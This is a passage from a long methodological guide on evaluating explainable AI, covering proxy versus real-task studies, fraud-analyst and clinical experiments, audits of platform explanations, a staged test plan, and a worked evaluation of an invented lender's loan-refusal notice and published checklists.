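Results from one level are useful at another only if someone has shown that the two are connected. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest collecting the results of many methods on many real tasks and looking for what similar tasks have in common. They expect time limits and expertise to matter more than the industry. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and removing an abusive post both require a quick decision about one case, whereas a scientist may study a model for days. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts' priorities likewise changed with the purpose of an explanation but not with the application.

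Explanations are still rarely tested on real tasks. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that researchers who study language models seldom run such tests, because they take a long time and each one covers a single application. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar where Stumpf complained that many studies of explanations never involve people.

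### Seven choices that make a study realistic

| Choice | Convenient version | Closer to a loan officer's work | Risk of the convenient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict the model's output | Approve, refuse or pass the file to a senior colleague | People must study an explanation that they could ignore at work |
| Data | A public dataset with a few tidy inputs | The bank's own files, with gaps and doubtful entries | Explanations look clearer than they will be |
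| Participants | Online volunteers | Officers from several branches | Volunteers lack the knowledge that officers use to check a reason |
| Incentives | A fixed fee | The officers' usual targets | People take more or less care than they would at work |
| Time pressure | Twenty cases and no limit | Three minutes per file for a whole shift | People read explanations that they would otherwise skip |
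| Error rate | The model is wrong half the time, or never | The model is wrong as often as in practice | People become too suspicious or too trusting |
| Comparison group | Officers without any help | Officers who see the score | The explanation gets the credit for the score |

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the last problem. Five anaesthetists had to detect when patients were at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. But nobody saw the predictions alone, so the study doesn't show what the explanations added.

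Few studies can be realistic in all seven ways. The evaluator should list each difference from real use and how it probably affects the result. For example, giving people unlimited time probably makes a complicated explanation look more helpful than it will be at work. If the explanation doesn't help even then, the bank has a good reason to drop it, but if it does help, the bank would still need to test it under time pressure.

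### When the proxy task gives a different answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it stood in for. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal, and was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar meals and half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

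In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no help.

| | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Actual task: similar meals | Actual task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
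| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. The proxy task also showed no difference in performance, but in the actual task people noticed far more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. Yet most of them trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who followed those preferences would have chosen the explanation that was worse for catching errors.

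Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting an AI's answer requires studying its explanation, but people judging a meal can simply accept the answer. In a further study, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them think harder. Think-aloud interviews are still a good way to collect misreadings, but people may read more carefully in them than an officer would at work.

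The "actual" task was fairly artificial, with online volunteers and a simulated AI. The groups also received different pay, $2 for about seven minutes of the proxy task and $5 for about ten minutes of the actual one, which could explain some of the contrast. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

An online retailer uses a model to score each purchase for its risk of fraud. The model approves purchases with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends most of the rest to human analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues later returned to the same retailer and the same analysts with a different design:

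| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud in the sample | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Lost revenue and time |
| Purchases per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each kind | 500 |
| Meaningless explanations as a control | None | Random inputs and irrelevant inputs |

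Both studies used three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

| What analysts saw | Jesus: accuracy | Jesus: seconds | Amarasinghe: accuracy | Amarasinghe: seconds | Amarasinghe: lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
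| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the later study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, and the explanations only slowed them down. A reader of the earlier study might instead conclude that the score misled analysts and that explanations undid most of the harm.

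The two studies differ less than they appear to, because neither showed that explanations improved accuracy beyond what the score alone achieved. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Only the effect of the score itself reversed between the studies.

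The share of fraud can change such results even if nobody decides differently. In the earlier study, analysts who saw only the purchase details caught 36% of the fraud and approved 84% of the honest purchases. With fraud at 15%, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of

0.15 × 0.36 + 0.85 × 0.84 = 0.77

The same calculation gives 72% with the score and between 78% and 80% with explanations. The purchase details alone had produced the best accuracy in the balanced sample, but at the real rate of fraud all three kinds of explanation would overtake them. (Analysts who expect less fraud may also behave differently, so this is only a rough estimate.)

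Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the retailer. For a purchase of value v, Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that approving an honest customer gains 4v, including future sales, declining one loses 0.8v, and missing a fraud loses 3v. If 15 of 100 purchases worth €100 each are fraudulent, perfect decisions would bring in 85 × €400 = €34,000.

- Approving everything is 85% accurate and loses 15 × €300 = €4,500, or 13.2%.
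- Catching 7 frauds and declining 10 honest customers is 82% accurate and loses 8 × €300 + 10 × €80 = €3,200, or 9.4%.

The more accurate policy costs the retailer €1,300 more.

None of the explanations significantly changed the lost revenue. With explanations, the analysts were sure of their decisions 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone, but they passed no fewer cases to senior colleagues.

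The later study is better evidence about this retailer, because its fraud rate, options and measure match the analysts' work. But the analysts always saw the conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the results, and three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general. By the formula used earlier, 500 purchases per condition are enough to detect a gain in accuracy of about 6 points, so a smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also changed several parts of the design at once, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered most.

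### What happens in workplaces

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. As in the workshop report described earlier, engineers were the main users of explanations. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers, and none served the people affected by the decisions. In all eight, the organisation judged explanations by a mathematical property, such as whether the contributions add up to the output, not by whether anyone made better decisions.

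The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, some took too long to compute, and some could reveal private data. These interviews took place before chatbots became common, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Field experiments can test what people do at work. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports one at a large fashion company where employees decide how many products to send to each shop. Employees received recommendations either from a model they could understand or from one they could not, and the two models performed similarly. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the model they could not understand and made better decisions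 with it.

In interviews with 14 employees, the researchers found two possible reasons. Some employees who could see how a model worked overestimated their understanding of it and rejected good advice. Others trusted the opaque model because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, the opaque model was also harder to question.

In most of the laboratory experiments described earlier, explanations led people to agree with a model more often. In this company, being able to understand the model led employees to agree with it less often. Experienced employees may have more reason than volunteers to argue with a model's recommendations. But the experiment compared two different models rather than one model with and without an explanation, so other differences between them could have contributed. The result also doesn't justify hiding reasons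 from refused applicants.

*Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examines how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to a system that recommends clearance prices. According to IESE Insight, most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara then gave managers easier-to-interpret feedback on their revenue, and those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. The feedback described the results of their decisions, not the model's reasoning. A bank should also compare explanations with this kind of feedback, which might help more.

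*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) examined how hospital staff respond to explanations of advice about their own work. Twelve ward managers and four nurses tested a prototype that suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted 4.44 suggestions on average without reasons and 4.50 with them, and were about equally confident in both cases.

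Eye tracking showed a difference that the acceptance rates did not. With reasons on the screen, the typical participant spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice, compared with 19% without them, and 64% on the shift plan, compared with 71%. The reasons may have saved participants some checking, or participants may have checked too little. The study did not measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, so its results don't show which.

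Participants also misread the bands that showed how uncertain the forecasts were. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored at least 0.94 on questions about which days needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 on questions about which days had the most or least certain forecasts. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, showing uncertainty was among the highest-rated qualities for supporting a decision, but even a valuable quality can fail because of how a screen presents it.

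The hospital used partly invented data and a simple set of rules produced the advice, so this was not a deployment. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a real deployment, in which 156 nurses used a scheduling system with SHAP explanations. Scheduling took less time and produced fewer errors, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. However, satisfied nurses may look at more explanations, and the time savings could come from the automatic scheduling rather than the explanations.

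### Auditing explanations from outside

Even without access to the model, outsiders can sometimes test an explanation that is already in use. In 2017, Facebook users could click a button to see why they were being shown an advertisement. Researchers bought advertisements, chose the target audience, and compared their choices with the explanations users received. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* summarises their finding that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

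This tests a live system against known answers. It checks the text people receive, including any mistakes introduced between the model and the screen, but it covers only what the researchers control. Meta has since given AI a larger role in choosing audiences, so an advertiser's own choices now have less influence on who sees an advertisement.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, examines TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. An auditor of such a system can create accounts and control everything they do. If an account has never posted a comment and the explanation mentions its comments, the explanation is false.

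*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. Findings from audits of a platform's explanations may also go out of date, so these audits should state when they were done and be easy to repeat.

A bank can audit itself in the same way by sending test applications through its live system and comparing each letter with the known record and decision. This could reveal, for example, that the letter-writing program still uses last month's model.

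### Research on the internals of large models

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that research that aims to explain large models by studying their internal activity has had too little practical effect, partly because researchers often use small models and simplified tasks. Many studies of language models, for instance, look at how a model predicts a single word or word fragment, but people use these models to write whole answers, and an explanation of one prediction may not hold for a long text. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest a similar gap, because tools that had uncovered behaviours planted in training did not help to predict the causes of ordinary behaviours.

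Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge a finding by whether it leads someone to take a useful action they would not otherwise have taken. They assess the proposed action on **concreteness**, which is how precisely the researchers describe it, and **validation**, which is how well they have tested that it works. Saying that a finding "could help safety research" meets neither criterion. A precise method for correcting a false fact stored in a model is concrete, and tests showing that it works and leaves other facts alone validate it.

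The test has to compare the method with simpler ways of reaching the same goal. Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals confidential information in 8% of test conversations. Researchers find a part of the model that contributes to the problem, switch it off and reduce the rate to 3%. If a one-sentence instruction to the chatbot alone reduces the rate to 2%, the researchers may be right about that part of the model, but the bank has no practical reason to switch it off. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which instructions and further training often controlled language models better than methods based on their internals.

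The computer scientist David Bau, by contrast, defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody knows in advance which techniques will be useful. Some evidence supports his view. Work from 2021 described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory without proposing a specific use, and later researchers used that idea to build methods for editing facts in the models. Funders who demanded an immediate application might have rejected the 2021 work.

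Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary and do not ask every study to be immediately useful. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight journals and funders should give to practical results. Evaluators have a simpler decision, because a bank that wants to rely on a finding needs a validated action, but a researcher who claims only to have learned something about a model does not.

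### What toy problems are good for

The main advantage of a toy problem is that someone knows the right answer, as with the three small models described earlier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* mentions another source of known answers, a model that people can read directly. Nobody has such answers for a large model whose reasoning is unknown.

Researchers can also use toy problems to isolate a cause. In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues could change how hard an explanation was to check while keeping everything else the same. A field experiment in a bank could show that officers do better with an explanation, but it would rarely show why.

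Tests on toy data and proxy tasks are also quick and harmless. No applicant loses a loan because of a flaw planted in a copy of a model, and a test that takes an afternoon can save months of work with busy professionals.

Such tests are better at exposing faults than at proving a method sound. When a method fails one, the evaluator should still check whether the fault could occur in practice. If a method fails only when two inputs are identical, and none of the bank's inputs are closely related, the failure is no reason to reject the method.

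### A staged plan

Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the later fraud study, recommend defining the use first, then choosing explanations along with alternatives that do not explain the model, and running cheap tests before expensive ones. They applied this to matching scientific papers with reviewers. In an inexpensive study with stand-in users, standard explanations made people more confident but worsened their decisions. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile worked better than either the explanations or no highlighting. The researchers plan to test highlighting in more realistic settings, where they no longer need to test the standard explanations.

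For the bank, the plan could have five stages:

| Stage | What the bank does | What it can rule out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | Runs the known-answer tests and claim checks, and calculates the possible gain | Explanations that are false or cannot improve the decision | Whether people understand them |
| Simplified task | Gives volunteers the quiz | Formats that people commonly misread | Whether people use them when deciding |
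| Real task with past cases | Has officers decide old files, and has past applicants check their own records | Explanations that do not help even attentive users | Whether the benefit survives routine and workload |
| Limited live trial | Assigns letters or branches to different versions at random | Benefits that appeared only under test conditions | Effects that take years |
| Monitoring | Repeats the checks after each update and tracks the indicators of harm | Explanations that have stopped working | Harms that nobody measures |

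Suppose the bank has 12 versions of a letter, and testing one version costs €200 without people, €2,000 with volunteers and €40,000 with real users. If five versions pass the first stage and two pass the second, the first three stages cost €92,400. Testing all 12 with real users would cost €480,000.

The saving carries a risk that the cheap tests will discard the best version. If each of the first two stages has a 20% chance of discarding it, the bank loses its best letter 36% of the time. The bank should therefore use the early stages to reject versions with a definite fault, such as a false statement or a common misreading, rather than to keep only the two highest-scoring ones. The meal experiment shows why, since performance with two explanations did not differ on the proxy task but differed considerably on the actual task.

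A live trial matters most when success depends on several steps. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, advise organisations to write down how a system's output leads to results for people and which steps someone has to observe in use. The applicant, for example, has to read the letter, notice a mistake and ask for a correction.

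Suppose 1,000 refused applicants include 50 with a mistake in their record. If 80% of the people in a test find a planted mistake, the bank might expect 40 corrections. At home, perhaps only half of the 50 read the letter explaining the refusal closely, 70% of those notice the mistake, and 40% of those contact the bank. The bank would then make 7 corrections, or 14% of the 50 (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14). A clearer letter could help more readers notice the mistake, but a form for reporting mistakes might lead to more corrections.

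The bank should not plant mistakes in real letters, but it can give applicants one of two versions at random, wait until the usual period for complaints is over, then check the files itself and correct every mistake it finds. To detect a rise in corrections from 14% to 30%, it would need about 100 people with a mistake for each version. If 5% of refused applicants have one, that means about 2,000 refusals per version, or 4,000 files to check in total.

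## Reaching a verdict from the evidence, worked through for a loan refusal

The earlier steps may give conflicting results. For example, applicants may find a letter clear but still be refused a loan after following its advice. The evaluator therefore finishes by combining the results into a verdict on one explanation for one purpose. The evaluator can approve the explanation, ask for changes, reject it or collect more evidence.

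### The full checklist

| Question | Evidence required | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the explanation, and what must they be able to do? | A specification with pass marks, dated before the tests | The stated purpose is only "transparency" or "understanding" | Write the specification, then collect new results |
| Does the explanation describe the model correctly? | The four tests that need no participants | A false statement, or numbers that nobody can reproduce | Repair or reject it before involving people |
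| Could any explanation improve the decision? | The best achievable score, compared with what people achieve now | The possible gain is below the pass mark | Look for new information or drop this purpose |
| What do readers conclude from it? | A quiz with separate scores for statements within and out of scope | Many readers draw a conclusion that the explanation does not support | State the limit, supply the missing answer and repeat the quiz |
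| When is that conclusion false? | Runs of the model around the target, for similar people and with later versions | Exceptions in the range on which readers rely | State the conditions, narrow the claim or change the method |
| Do people decide better with it? | A randomised comparison with the output alone, split by whether the model was right | People follow more of the model's errors | Make the explanation easier to check, or show only the output |
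| What happens to people who act on it? | Results of new applications, costs to applicants, and repayments | People do what it recommends and still fail | Correct the advice and contact those who received it |
| Can readers detect unfair treatment? | A test with a fair and an unfair model, and approval rates by group | It reassures readers equally about both models | Fix the rule for selecting reasons and give an outside auditor access |
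| Does the evidence apply to real use? | A list of differences between test and use, then a limited live trial | The benefit disappears under normal working conditions | Redesign the explanation or return to an earlier stage |
| Will it stay correct? | Checks after every update, and a named person who must respond | Old explanations no longer hold | Recalculate them, tell the recipients or withdraw them |

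Some questions do not apply to every explanation. A refused applicant does not use the model to make decisions. An evaluator of her refusal letter can therefore skip the two questions about improving decisions, but should write down why.

### An invented lender's refusal notice

An invented lender writes a new refusal notice to help people qualify for a loan later. The notice names a change that would lead to approval and promises that 90% of people who make it will succeed when they apply again. The lender randomly assigns 1,000 refused applicants to the new notice and another 1,000 to its standard notice, then follows both groups for a year. These are the results for the new notice:

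| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Received the new notice | 1,000 |
| Had no feasible change that would lead to approval | 200 |
| Received a counterfactual | 800 |
| Made the change and applied again | 300 |
| Of these, got approval | 210 |
| Of these, met an updated model and were unsuccessful | 60 |
| Of these, had changed in another respect and were unsuccessful | 30 |

Another 30 people got approval without making the recommended change, which brings the total to 240 of 1,000. With the standard notice, 200 of 1,000 people later got approval. The difference and its 95% interval are

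0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.04 ± 0.036

or 4 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 7.6. The evaluator compares the results with the requirements in the specification:

| Requirement | Result | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of people who make the change get approval | 70% | Failed |
| More people get approval than with the standard notice, and the 95% interval is above zero | 4 points more | Passed |
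| At least 80% of readers find a mistake planted in a test record | The lender did not run this test | Open |

According to the notice, about 30 of the 300 people should have failed, but 90 did. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 65% to 75%, below the 90% that the notice implied. The 60 additional failures outnumber the 40 additional approvals. The lender also cannot credit the notice with all 210 successes, because 200 people succeeded with the standard notice.

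Most recipients call the notice clear, so the wording is not the main problem, but their answers are not evidence that the advice works. A clear promise may even lead more people to rely on it.

The evaluator should not approve a notice that makes a false promise. Rejecting it would also be a mistake, because it probably helps some people and both causes of failure have a remedy. The verdict is to revise it as follows:

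- Remove the 90% figure until results support it.
- Print an expiry date. Until then, approve anyone who meets the target, even if the model has changed, unless they can no longer afford the loan.
- State which other facts have to stay the same, as on an explanation card.
- Tell people without a feasible change that nothing they can do would currently lead to approval.
- Give every recipient a copy of their record and a form for reporting mistakes, and test whether readers find planted ones.
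- Run the present model on the targets of the 500 people who received a counterfactual but have not acted on it, and write to those whose target is out of date.

If the lender had honoured the targets of all 60 people assessed by the updated model, 270 of the 300 would have succeeded, exactly 90%. Total approvals would have been 300, or 10 points more than with the standard notice. This is the most the expiry date could have achieved, and the real effect might have been smaller because some of the 60 might no longer have been able to afford the loan.

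The revised notice needs a new trial. By the earlier formula, the trial needs about 60 people who make the change to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 70%. If 30% of recipients make the change, as in the first trial, the lender has to send about 200 notices.

The lender also has to wait for repayments. With the earlier figures (€1,000 earned on a repaid loan, €5,000 lost on a default), 40 additional loans lose money overall if 7 or more of them default. Nobody can tell which 40 of the 240 borrowers would not have got a loan with the standard notice, so the lender should compare the total profit from the two groups.

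### The same counterfactuals for an engineer

Engineers at the same lender want to find faults in the model before its next release. Suppose 40 engineers each inspect a copy of the model with a planted fault that makes it refuse some people because their income is too high. Half of them see records, scores and the counterfactuals from the notice, and the other half see only records and scores. The specification requires at least 75% of the engineers who see the counterfactuals to find the fault. Of those 20 engineers, 16 (80%) find it, compared with 7 of the 20 who don't see the counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals pass.

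Engineers use the same output differently. They can run the model again within seconds, so a misleading clue wastes little of their time, whereas an applicant may learn only after a year that her target was wrong. A target that expires with the next update does not mislead an engineer who is inspecting the current version. Advice to earn less money is absurd for an applicant, but it may help an engineer find the fault in the model.

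Published guidance also separates these uses. Orgad and colleagues match engineers with explanations of a model's errors, and end users with a general reason in ordinary language. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, suggest troubleshooting medical models by comparing the values of the inputs that contribute most in correct and incorrect predictions. A patient could do little with that comparison. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, want every explanation method to come with a list of its intended uses, partly to prevent harm from using it for something else. The lender should therefore record two verdicts and state the purpose of each.

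### When criteria conflict

An average score is a poor way to resolve a conflict. If the lender's notice gets 5 out of 5 for clarity, 5 for accuracy on the day it was sent and 1 for whether the lender kept the promise in it, the average is 3.7, which looks acceptable. Brankovic and colleagues ask clinicians to rate an explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability, and warn that the total is meaningful only as a general impression. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, accept that a number might help people reach agreement, but not that it should determine the verdict.

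No fixed ranking of criteria suits every purpose. Sokol and Flach cite a study in favour of explanations that carry over to other cases, even if they describe the model less exactly. They also cite researchers who reply that the right choice depends on the application.

The evaluator can instead decide in a fixed order. An explanation must first meet minimum requirements, such as being true, fulfilling legal duties and achieving a minimum result for each group of recipients. It must then reach the pass mark for its main purpose. The evaluator compares only the versions that do both on cost, convenience and secondary purposes.

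Suppose the lender considers a stricter target that would still lead to approval after a small change in the model. Fewer people manage to reach it:

| | Present target | Stricter target |
|---|---|---|
| People who make the change | 300 | 200 |
| Successful | 210 (70%) | 180 (90%) |
| Unsuccessful | 90 | 20 |

The present target leads to 30 more approvals, while the stricter one spares 70 people wasted effort. The stricter target is the better choice here because the specification requires a 90% success rate. A lender that cared only about the number of approvals would choose the present one, but it would have to tell people that 30% of those who follow the advice are still refused.

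Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, recommend looking first for a measure that meets several requirements at once, and justifying a trade-off only if a conflict remains. Honouring the present target until an expiry date is such a measure, because it could keep the larger number of approvals and also reach 90%. Some conflict remains because the lender bears the risk. If the updated model is right that the 60 people have an 80% chance of repaying, the lender loses an average of €200 per loan, or €12,000 in total. A shorter expiry period would reduce this cost but give applicants less time. The lender should record which period it chose and why.

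### Setting thresholds and choosing judges

The lender's gain of 4 points would pass a requirement that the interval lie above zero but fail a requirement of at least 5 points. Either threshold would sound reasonable to someone who already knew the result, so the specification has to set the threshold before the trial.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) offers a good model for judging fairly. It tested whether asking scientists for a completed checklist improves reports of animal research. The researchers specified their main outcomes in advance. Two trained judges scored each paper independently, without knowing its group, and a third resolved disagreements. The researchers later removed six questions they decided were not strictly necessary, before they learned which papers belonged to which group. An evaluator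 who has to change a threshold late should also do it before learning which results belong to which group, and keep a record of the change.

For the loan notice, different people should judge different requirements. Someone with access to the model can confirm that the targets are correct. People who have been refused a loan can better judge whether a change is feasible, because they know what it would take. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts for each rating, since experts reason differently.

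The person who signs the final verdict should not depend on the product's success. Hogeschool Utrecht's *Checklist Explainable AI*, written for the financial sector, assigns the evaluation to a model validator but makes the product owner accountable for it. At many firms the product owner also wants to launch on time. A risk officer or outside evaluator with the power to stop the notice would be a safer choice.

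### Monitoring after launch and after updates

A verdict applies to a particular model, notice and group of recipients. If one of these changes, the evaluator has to repeat the tests that the change could affect:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model or moves the cut-off | Claim checks, all unexpired targets and fairness tests, before the new version goes live |
| The lender changes the wording, layout or language of the notice | The quiz, with separate results for each group |
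| A different language model writes the notice | A check of the stated reasons against the scoring model, then the quiz |
| The lender offers a new product or reaches new kinds of applicants | The specification, and tests with those applicants |
| The model's error rate changes | Reliance measures for staff who see the explanation, and defaults among people who followed the advice |

Problems can also appear when the lender has changed nothing, so it should track results continuously. The 300 new applications in the trial amount to about 25 a month. If the true success rate is 90%, 6 or more of 25 people would fail by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate has fallen to 70%, this would happen in about 81% of months. Six failures in a month is therefore a useful threshold for an alarm. The lender should also decide in advance what the alarm triggers, for instance that a named employee stops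 the printing of targets until someone has found the cause.

Sokol and Flach advise numbering the versions of the document that describes an explanation method, so that readers spot updates. The lender can number its verdicts the same way and print the version number on each notice. If an applicant complains a year later, staff can see which model and tests her notice relied on.

### What published checklists ask and omit

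Van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues (2022), in *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, describe developing the Utrecht list by reviewing earlier work, holding 15 interviews about four uses of AI at a lender and a bank, and discussing a draft with 19 people in focus groups. The lender, Floryn, uses SHAP to show sales officers which inputs counted for or against an application, so that they can discuss these with the applicant by phone. The researchers found that the most urgent problem was putting such results into words that staff could understand.

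| List | What it asks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hogeschool Utrecht | 18 checkpoints on goals, risks, recipients, content, delivery and methods, with a responsible role for each | Pass marks, results for people who act on an explanation, and new checks after an update |
| Sokol and Flach | 36 properties of an explanation method, including its audience, its consistency and what it reveals about the model | Pass marks and a verdict for a particular use |
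| Orgad and colleagues | A goal, an audience, a concrete action, proof that the action works, realistic tests and a comparison with simpler methods | Monitoring after launch and effects on decision subjects |
| Brankovic and colleagues | 14 items on an explanation's purpose, clinical value, correctness, consistency and limits, some with rating scales | Fixed pass marks and results for patients |

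These lists have different aims, so an omission is not always a fault. Sokol and Flach describe methods that people may use in many settings, and no single pass mark would suit them all. Orgad and colleagues address researchers, who rarely run a service after publishing a paper.

Still, a lender that relied on one of these lists alone could miss the failure in the example. Only one of Utrecht's 18 checkpoints concerns evaluating the explanations. One of its three questions is how to measure satisfaction, and the notice would score well on satisfaction. Sokol and Flach ask whether an explanation stays similar after retraining on the same data, but lenders usually update their models with new data. A panel using the scales of Brankovic and colleagues might rate the targets highly actionable without knowing that 30% of people who reach them fail.

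The list by Orgad and colleagues comes closest, because it requires researchers to carry out the proposed action and demonstrate its effects. It also includes a comparison with simpler methods, which would have led the lender to test the new notice against the standard one. But a trial that ended before the model update would have shown a success rate of about 90%, and the list does not require a later check.

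### Whether checklists become box-ticking

Critics object that people may complete a checklist instead of thinking. Prégent and Grinbaum report two forms of this objection: that ethical judgment depends on context, so no fixed set of questions can replace it, and that a completed list can give the false impression that a system meets the requirements. *Thorny Roses* (2023) cites Widder and Nafus, who argue that checklists shift responsibility away from the people who create the software.

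Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of box-ticking in surgery. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, they compared hospital records with video of 45 operations in one Danish operating room. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently, although the checklist is partly meant to make the team talk. The paper also cites many studies in which the checklist reduced deaths and complications, and others that found no such benefit, so a checklist can be useful even if people follow it imperfectly.

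In the trial by Hair and colleagues, the journal PLOS ONE asked researchers to complete a checklist for about half of 1,689 submitted papers and state where they had reported each item. None of the accepted papers in either group reported every item. Reporting improved for only one of the 38 items, how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers described in the checklist group and 52.1% in the other group. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers.

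Hair and colleagues contrast this with ten Nature journals, where reporting improved relative to similar journals after a checklist became mandatory. The contrast suggests that merely asking for a completed form achieves little. It does not prove that enforcement explains the different results, because the two checklists and the journals also differed in several other ways.

There is much less evidence about checklists for AI. In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) examined 17 reviews of tools for ethical AI, including checklists. According to one of those reviews, fewer than a third of the tools directly address how to evaluate whether their use has succeeded. Kijewski and colleagues also found that most tools concern design and development, and that there is little guidance for monitoring a system in use.

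Supporters of checklists reply that the problem lies in how people use them. Van den Berg and colleagues describe theirs as a set of reminders for professionals, not a list to tick off, but they report no test of whether it works that way. Prégent and Grinbaum have small groups debate which issues are most serious and justify the measures they choose. This makes mechanical answers harder in a three-hour training session, but a team with a launch date may skip the debate.

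A better safeguard is to require evidence that someone else can check. The invented lender could truthfully answer "yes" to questions on a form about whether its notice was clear, whether it suggested an action and whether people had tested it. If the lender also had to report the success rate next to the promised rate, it would have to write 70% next to 90%. An outsider can pick a few answers at random and ask for the underlying files. If 3 of the 10 answers lack evidence, an outsider who checks 3 has a 71% chance of finding at least one of them.

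Employees also need to be able to report a failure safely. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises Microsoft researchers' interviews with people who build AI systems, and notes that raising a problem can have negative social consequences. An engineer who expects trouble for writing "failed" may look for a more favourable interpretation of the result, which is another reason to have someone outside the product team sign the verdict.

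Nobody has tested whether the ten questions above lead to better verdicts. A lender could test this by giving several teams the same file on a notice with planted faults, assigning the questions to half of the teams at random, and counting the faults each team finds.
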